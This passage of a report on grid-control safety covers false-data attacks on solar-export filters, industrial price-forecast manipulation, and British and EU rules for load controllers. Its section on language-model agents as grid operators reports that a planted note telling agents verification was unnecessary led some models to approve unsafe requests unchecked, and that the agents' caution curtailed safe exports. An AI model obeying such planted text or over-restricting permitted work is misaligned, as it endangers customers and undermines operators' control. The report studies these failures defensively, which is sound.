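Refusing 22% of safe requests is a substantial drawback, but the rate is high partly because every safe request in the test lay within 1% of the limit. Before the trial stage, the new filter refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An operator could therefore reserve the extra check for close decisions. More accurate meters would also help. When Xia reduced their constant error from 0.5% to 0.1%, refusals of safe requests before the trial stage fell from 36% to 9%.

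Xia tested whether the new filter did better only because it had more data or refused more requests. The test gave the same four readings to an ordinary state estimator and adjusted both methods to refuse safe requests about equally often. The estimator approved 31.9% of unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% for the filter's direct check. The estimator had blended the true readings with the false ones, which removed only about a sixth of the error in its estimate.

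The direct check's advantage was much smaller when the estimator gave all the solar data very little weight. That version of the estimator approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, and its difference from the direct check could be due to chance. It did better than the direct check when only one aggregator's data was false. But it requires the operator to know in advance which source to distrust, while the direct check is a single sum per meter that an auditor can repeat by hand.

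### Manipulation adapted to the filter

Xia also tested each filter against a simulated adversary who knew how it worked. The new filter still predicted voltage rise partly from data that the solar systems reported about themselves, and when the adversary falsified that data, the filter approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia closed this gap by basing the prediction on the export limits that the operator had set, which the operator knows without relying on the devices' reports.

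After this change, 20% of unsafe requests passed, compared with 78% for the estimator with the four meter readings and 36% for the one that discounted solar data. The new filter passed only 1.7% of the more dangerous requests, those that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. But the adversary chose from a fixed set of strategies, so the worst case could be higher than 20%.

The first version of the filter followed Xia's design rules as originally understood but still had a hidden dependence on the suspect data. An operator who adds an independent meter therefore also has to trace every other input to the safety claim.

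### Errors in the records

Wrong records caused fewer failures than deliberately falsified data, but the new filter prevented a smaller share of the failures from wrong records. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that were approved.

| Error | Usual filter | Xia's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line has more resistance to current than recorded | 24% | 10% |
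| Inverter's voltage control is off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's setting misreported | 14% | 1% |

Distribution lines carry power on three wires, called phases, and most homes connect to only one. If the records list a solar system on the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. The smart meters are independent of the solar companies, but they don't fully solve this problem because the operator uses the same records to tell which meter is on which phase.

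The trial caught many of these cases, though it was often too small to distinguish a wrong prediction from measurement noise. A larger trial would be more informative but could push the voltage over the limit.

Xia's results come from single moments in one simulated network, and all the requests came from one part of it. The simulated meters responded instantly, whereas real smart meters take minutes to respond to a special request, an acceptable delay for a decision about solar export. Many homes already have such meters, so the main cost, which Xia did not estimate, may be the communication and staff needed to use them this way.

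### Language-model agents as grid operators

Utilities so far use AI mainly to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). An expert told Wilden that one obstacle to wider use is that most utilities could not later work out what data an AI system had used or why it acted.

The French transmission operator RTE is experimenting with agents that prepare and run simulations for its engineers. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, report that in early tests an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis, including on grids of realistic size. They want a human expert to approve critical actions, and they say several problems, including reliability over long tasks, must be solved before operational use.

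*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) describes a test that scores such agents on whether their conclusions pass a hidden engineering check, however convincing their explanations sound. But Xia points out that the test's grid data is always correct.

Xia had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on export requests. The agents could run the state estimator, predict an action's effect, read smart meters and carry out a trial, and each result was labeled with its source. Nobody told them to verify anything. Xia expected them to fail like the usual filter.

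The agents read smart meters in 89% to 100% of cases. Under false data, they faced 174 unsafe requests and caused no violations, while a simple script that relied on the false estimate carried out all of them. The agents noticed that the meters near the solar systems read higher than the estimate, and they reduced the request, refused it or passed it to a human.

This caution was easy to undermine. In some runs, the data included a note in which an aggregator said verification was unnecessary. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places. The note did not affect Opus's decisions. Wrong phase records led Haiku to cause four violations and Sonnet one in 23 unsafe requests. Adding Xia's rules to the agents' instructions did not clearly help, since Haiku then caused one violation, Sonnet four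 and Opus two.

Xia then applied the new filter to the decisions that the agents had made without those instructions. It removed seven of the eight violations and caused no new ones. The agents' caution also reduced exports in safe cases with correct data. They allowed only 68% to 76% of the requested export, compared with 96% for the trusting script when the filter checked its decisions.

In a second experiment, Xia offered the filter to Haiku and Sonnet as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, which rose from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, in 164 unsafe cases each. These small differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations were requests that the filter had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors.

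Enforcement therefore added little for agents that already chose to check. For a script that never asked for approval, the requirement prevented all 72 violations but also blocked every safe request. An operator cannot know in advance that an agent will stay careful, and the note showed that a sentence in the data can change its behavior. The experiments covered one family of models and at most a few dozen unsafe requests per condition, so they cannot be used to rank the models or measure rare failures.

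### False price forecasts in industrial demand response

False data can also affect consumers who adjust their electricity use. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) asked whether a factory that plans production around forecast electricity prices could lose so much from altered data that it would do better to run at a constant rate.

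Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network to predict the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. A second program used the predicted prices to plan the cheapest schedule for a plant. They altered the network's inputs by different amounts, then calculated what each resulting schedule would have cost at the real prices of November 2024. They judged by eye how large the changes could be before a person would probably notice them.

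Within that range, a generic flexible plant kept about 90% of its savings. The table shows results for models of four real kinds of plant under the more harmful of two ways of altering the data.

| Plant | Monthly saving from demand response | Loss from hard-to-notice changes | Loss from the largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
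| Aluminum | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

When the changes were hard to notice, the four plants kept 93% to 96% of their savings. Only the aluminum plant would have done better at a constant rate, and only when the changes were large enough to be obvious. More flexible plants lost more money but about the same share of their savings. November was a fairly demanding month for this test. In summer, solar power gives prices such a strong daily pattern that demand response stayed profitable even under the largest changes.

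The size of the forecasting error was a poor measure of the damage. One way of altering the data caused price forecast errors two to three times as large as the other did, but cost the plants much less. If every hour looks €20 more expensive, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, and the schedule stays the same. A company that monitors only the average error of its forecasts could therefore miss the errors that cost it the most.

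Demand response exposes a plant to losses it would not otherwise face, but in this study they were much smaller than the benefit. Kortmann and Cramer assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the forecasting network, which an outsider would rarely have. But they used a simple attack method and expect that a more sophisticated one could cause larger losses.

False prices also could not make a plant exceed its own limits, because the scheduling program enforced those separately. The study measured each plant's electricity bill, not the load on the grid, so it doesn't show whether many plants could together exceed a shared limit if they planned production with the same wrong forecast.

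## Limits set by grid operators and regulators

Training, safety filters and proofs all depend on conditions that manipulation can undermine, such as cooperating neighbors or accurate measurements. Fuses, relays and load shedding act on the physical system whatever a controller does, but they work by cutting customers off. Grid operators and regulators therefore add measures that take effect earlier, including random delays, limits on each connection that change over time, and legal duties for companies that control many devices.

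### Random delays

A home car charger draws about 7 kW. If 100,000 chargers start at the moment a cheap night tariff begins, demand rises by 700 MW in one step. With the lower minimum inertia that NESO has argued for in Britain, frequency would initially fall by

50 × 0.7 / (2 × 102) ≈ 0.17 Hz per second

If each charger first waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, about 167 start each second, and demand rises by

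700 MW / 600 s ≈ 1.2 MW per second

The number of chargers that start each second has a standard deviation of only about 13, or 0.09 MW. The chargers add 12 MW in the first ten seconds, which leaves reserves and operators plenty of time to respond. The average wait is five minutes, which hardly matters to someone charging a car overnight.

Britain introduced this delay in its 2021 regulations for car chargers. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on draft regulations for smart appliances, would extend it to heat pumps, storage heaters, some water heaters and home batteries. The delay would be up to ten minutes where there is a risk of "herding", the government's word for many devices acting together.

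The same regulations would create one such risk. They would require appliances to come with default operating hours outside the evening peak, unless the customer has a flexibility contract. Owners could change the hours, but the thermostats set to 6:00 suggest that many people keep a default.

Some companies interpreted the 2021 regulations as letting owners switch the delay off permanently. The new draft lets an owner skip it only for a single event, such as a charging session that must start immediately.

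A delay slows a rise in demand without making it smaller. After ten minutes, all 100,000 chargers are running and drawing 700 MW, so the delay does little to protect a street cable that cannot carry all the chargers connected to it. In the earlier example of 10,000 paused heaters, spreading the restarts over ten minutes would still end with every heater running, and their combined demand would be far above what the network can carry. The network has only 5 MW to spare above the usual load, so the houses would need at least three hours to recover the missing 15 megawatt-hours safely.

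The delay is also part of the device's own software, so it offers no protection if someone has altered that software. To prevent such alteration, the draft regulations would require manufacturers to follow a European cybersecurity standard for connected devices and to fit a sensor that detects tampering. These measures would make manipulation less likely but would not limit its effect. The rules would also apply only to appliances that manufacturers or importers newly place on the market, so they would not cover older heat pumps and batteries.

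Devices responding to a load controller's instructions are also exempt from the delay, because a heat pump that waits up to ten minutes cannot serve as a reserve that has to act within seconds. But a delay would be most useful under coordinated control, and the British attack study concluded that even short delays would help. In response, the government lets load controllers adjust the delay remotely and makes them responsible for grid stability through their licence.

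BEAMA, a British trade association for makers of electrical equipment, has objected to parts of the plan. It wants the government to minimize the random delay for car charging, and it warns that two changes to the charger rules within 18 months would raise costs and risk confusing customers.

Delays cause a problem for heating that they do not cause for overnight charging, because a heat pump may change its output many times a day. The controller in the Madrid house acted every half hour, so a delay applied to every change could take up a third of that interval. If a controller were trained in a simulator without delays, its actions would also take effect later than they did in training. Developers could include the delay in training, but occupants might still notice slower heating.

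### Restarting after an outage

When power returns after a blackout, every appliance that was running may restart at the same time. A working group of government officials, NESO and local network companies raised this concern, and the consultation proposes how appliances should behave.

| Event | Proposed behavior |
|---|---|
| Power returns, appliance has a flexibility service | Cancel earlier scheduled instructions, randomize any load that continues, and wait for new instructions |
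| Power returns, appliance has no such service | Resume after a random delay |
| Owner switches the appliance on by hand | Start at once |
| Communication fails | Continue as before |
| Communication returns | Continue as before |

Appliances are instructed to continue as before when their internet connection fails, although stopping is a common fallback. If every appliance stopped, a fault at one telecommunications company could suddenly change demand across the country. However, an appliance following a harmful instruction would keep following it after losing contact with the company that could correct it.

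The government proposed making these rules voluntary at first and legally binding from 2029. For more than a year before then, manufacturers could sell appliances under the new regulations without following the voluntary rules.

### Operating envelopes

An operating envelope is a limit on how much power a home or business may take from the network or send into it, which the network company changes as conditions change. Suppose 40 homes share a transformer that can carry 100 kW in either direction, and 20 of them have solar panels. A fixed limit has to be safe even if nobody on the street is using electricity, so each solar home may export

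100 / 20 = 5 kW

On an afternoon when the other 20 homes are using 60 kW, each solar home can export

(100 + 60) / 20 = 8 kW

The network company centrally calculates each home's share of the capacity, and the home's controller decides which appliances to run within that limit. This is the reserved-share rule described earlier, except that the shares are recalculated often enough to waste less capacity. The calculation usually has to consider voltage as well as the transformer's rating.

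Australia has used this approach for rooftop solar. In South Australia, the network company SA Power Networks offers many new solar customers a choice between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW and a flexible limit between 1.5 and 10 kW. The fixed limit has to be safe in the worst hour of the year, while the flexible limit falls to 1.5 kW only when the local network is congested. A fixed limit can therefore leave up to 8.5 kW of export capacity per customer unused the rest of the time.

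Envelopes directly address the combined effect of many devices on a local network, and they work the same way whether the controller is a thermostat, a predictive controller or a learned policy. They have three weaknesses as a defense against coordinated manipulation.

First, the limit works only if the customer's equipment obeys it, and equipment with altered software might not. The company can use a separate meter to check compliance, but only after the power has flowed. Second, a wrong network record or a false measurement could lead the company to set limits that are too loose, as in Xia's study of solar export.

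The third weakness is that an envelope limits how much power a home may use, but usually not how fast its use may change. If 100,000 homes each have permission to draw another 7 kW, they can all start drawing it in the same second without exceeding any envelope. A delay protects the grid's frequency from this kind of sudden jump in demand, while an envelope protects a cable from a lasting overload.

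A South Australian solar system on a flexible export limit drops to exporting at most 1.5 kW if it loses its internet connection. This is safe for one street, but if 50,000 homes exporting 5 kW each did this at once, the grid would lose 175 MW of supply. A gradual or staggered fallback would avoid this sudden loss.

### The 300 MW threshold in Britain

Britain is developing unusually specific rules for load controllers, the companies that control many small devices. It aims for 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from households and businesses by 2030, but load controllers have had no legal cybersecurity duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose such duties on the largest of them.

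According to the UK government's *Large load controllers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, the bill would cover any company able to control smart appliances with a combined capacity of 300 MW or more, equivalent to about 43,000 car chargers of 7 kW each. The total uses each appliance's manufacturer-stated capacity, even if the appliances rarely run at the same time. This is sensible because coordinated control can make them do so.

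Companies above the threshold would have to take proportionate measures to prevent security incidents and limit their effects, and would have to report significant incidents. The rules would also cover intermediaries that can process or change a load controller's signals. The energy department and Ofgem would share enforcement, with powers to inspect companies and impose penalties.

The policy paper illustrates the risk with a hypothetical company that controls 500 MW. Malicious software disables the company's systems on a day when the grid is already under strain, and demand suddenly drops. The paper suggests that early notification could have let the grid operator intervene faster and avoid widespread disconnections.

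Grid frequency can leave its normal range in seconds, so reporting is unlikely to help in time. The bill would require companies to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Reports are more useful when someone discovers an intrusion before it causes harm, and the bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that have not yet disrupted a service.

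A threshold based on company size accounts for the combined effect of one company's devices, but not of several companies together. Four companies that each controlled slightly less than 300 MW would not be covered, even though together they would control almost 1,200 MW, more than the 1,027 MW rise that triggered load shedding in the British simulation without batteries. A lower threshold would cover them, but it would also impose the same duties on much smaller businesses.

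### The load control licence

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the government's decisions after a consultation. Companies that send instructions to domestic-scale appliances or sell flexibility services to consumers would need a separate licence from Ofgem, even below the threshold.

Licensed load controllers would have to meet cybersecurity requirements. New licensees would have 18 months from March 2028 to show that they comply, so some might not have to do so until September 2029. Some companies had asked for 24 months, and Ofgem will be able to grant extensions. Ofgem has also decided to treat a licence as granted if it cannot rule on the application within the transition period, so some companies may hold a licence before Ofgem has finished examining them.

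The government also plans to exempt companies that control devices for the customer's benefit and do not provide services to network operators or wholesale electricity traders. It was still inviting comments on the exemption's wording when it published its decisions, and it is considering different treatment for small companies.

A service that only moves each customer's heating to the cheapest hours might qualify for this exemption, even though many such services responding to the same prices could cause a loss of diversity and create a new peak. Depending on the final definitions, the service's instructions might also be exempt from the random delay. The 300 MW threshold should still cover the largest companies, but its duties concern security incidents, which do not include a peak that results from every program working as intended.

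### The load control check

The licence condition closest to this problem is the "load control check". Before sending instructions, a load controller would have to assess their possible effects on both the appliances and the wider electricity system, and have safeguards against unintended results. It would also have to use trusted, validated data and check it for irregularities. The condition applies to the instructions whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned policy chose them.

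Of the 25 organizations that answered the question about this condition, 14 agreed with the draft, five were neutral and six disagreed. Most objectors accepted the aim but considered the phrase "unintended or adverse consequences" too broad. They feared that companies would interpret it in different ways and that nobody could tell who was responsible when a customer or another company had contributed to the outcome. Some pointed out that load controllers often cannot see how devices perform or the state of the local network. Several preferred to put technical requirements into existing industry codes.

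The government replied that companies have to consider foreseeable risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but that it does not expect them to prevent every bad outcome or answer for matters beyond their reasonable control. The government intends to keep the condition, work with Ofgem on guidance, and learn from the controls companies already use.

That reply makes the duty more workable, but most of what the duty requires would still have to be set out in the guidance. A company can foresee some effects. It can add up the changes in demand its own instructions will cause in the next few seconds, and stagger the instructions if the total is too large. It can do the same for the rebound when a pause ends.

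Effects that involve other companies are harder to account for. Two load controllers could each check the wider system and still use the same spare capacity on a cable, like the two safety filters in the earlier example, so the objection about missing network data is serious. Companies could meet a stricter duty if network operators gave them operating envelopes, or if a central body compared their plans before they acted, but the condition as the government describes it requires neither.

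The guidance also needs to define "validated". If it accepts the usual bad-data tests, or a second reading from the same source, a company could comply while relying on manipulated data, as Xia's results show. Requiring companies to compare important readings with an independent source would be stricter, but probably too slow for instructions that must take effect within seconds.

### Where the British rules stood in December 2026

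Most of this regime had not taken effect by 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay for car chargers | In force under the 2021 regulations | Clarified rules six months after the new regulations are made |
| Wider appliance regulations | Draft published in December 2025, consultation closed in February 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| Behavior after outages | Proposed as voluntary guidance | Legal requirement from 2029 |
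| Load control licence and check | Government decisions published in August 2026, regulations due in Parliament in autumn 2026 | Applications from March 2027, licence required from March 2028 |
| 300 MW threshold | Bill still in Parliament | Secondary legislation after the bill becomes law, no date set |

The government had planned to put the appliance regulations before Parliament in the first half of 2026. In its August decisions on the licence, it still treated them as forthcoming, with the same start date.

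In August, ministers proposed further measures for the UK's cybersecurity bill, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). An amendment tabled on 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December (Business Quarter).

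A House of Lords committee thought the bill did not go far enough. It wanted wider cybersecurity regulation and enough resources for regulators to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Resources are important for the load control check because Ofgem staff will have to judge whether a company's steps were reasonable.

### European Union rules

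The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Its developer must manage its risks, test it, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

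The definition of a safety component covers only systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. A learned safety filter on a transmission grid could therefore qualify, but a program that lowers a house's heating bill probably would not, even though 100,000 copies of that program could affect the grid more than the filter does.

The Act requires the systems it covers to be resilient to errors and faults that arise from interaction with other systems. A regulator could read this as a reason to test many controllers together. But the Act does not limit their combined load, and its duties apply to each system individually and to the organizations that supply or use it.

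The EU's cybersecurity code for electricity, in force since June 2024, comes closer to addressing the shared problem. It uses an index to measure how much a cyberattack on a company could disrupt electricity flows between countries, and companies above set thresholds must meet stricter requirements. EU law counts aggregators as electricity companies, so the code, much like the British threshold, can account for thousands of small devices controlled by one company.

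The code also requires risk assessments for individual companies, countries, regions and the EU as a whole. The wider assessments can cover several companies failing together, which a threshold for each company cannot. However, the code is meant to address cyberattacks, not problems that arise without an intruder, such as a common price response or a badly chosen default setting.

### International guidance on AI in industrial control

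In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity center published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK joined them in publishing it. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes, such as those in power stations and waterworks.

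The guidance has four principles: organizations should understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to be able to keep the plant running if the AI system fails. It also warns against using language models to make safety decisions in these environments.

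Much of this advice matches the precautions in Google's cooling system. It suits a plant with one owner, who can test the AI system against the rest of the equipment and decide when to switch it off. The guidance is voluntary and addresses each organization separately. An aggregator could follow all four principles and still not know what a competitor's devices on the same cable are about to do.
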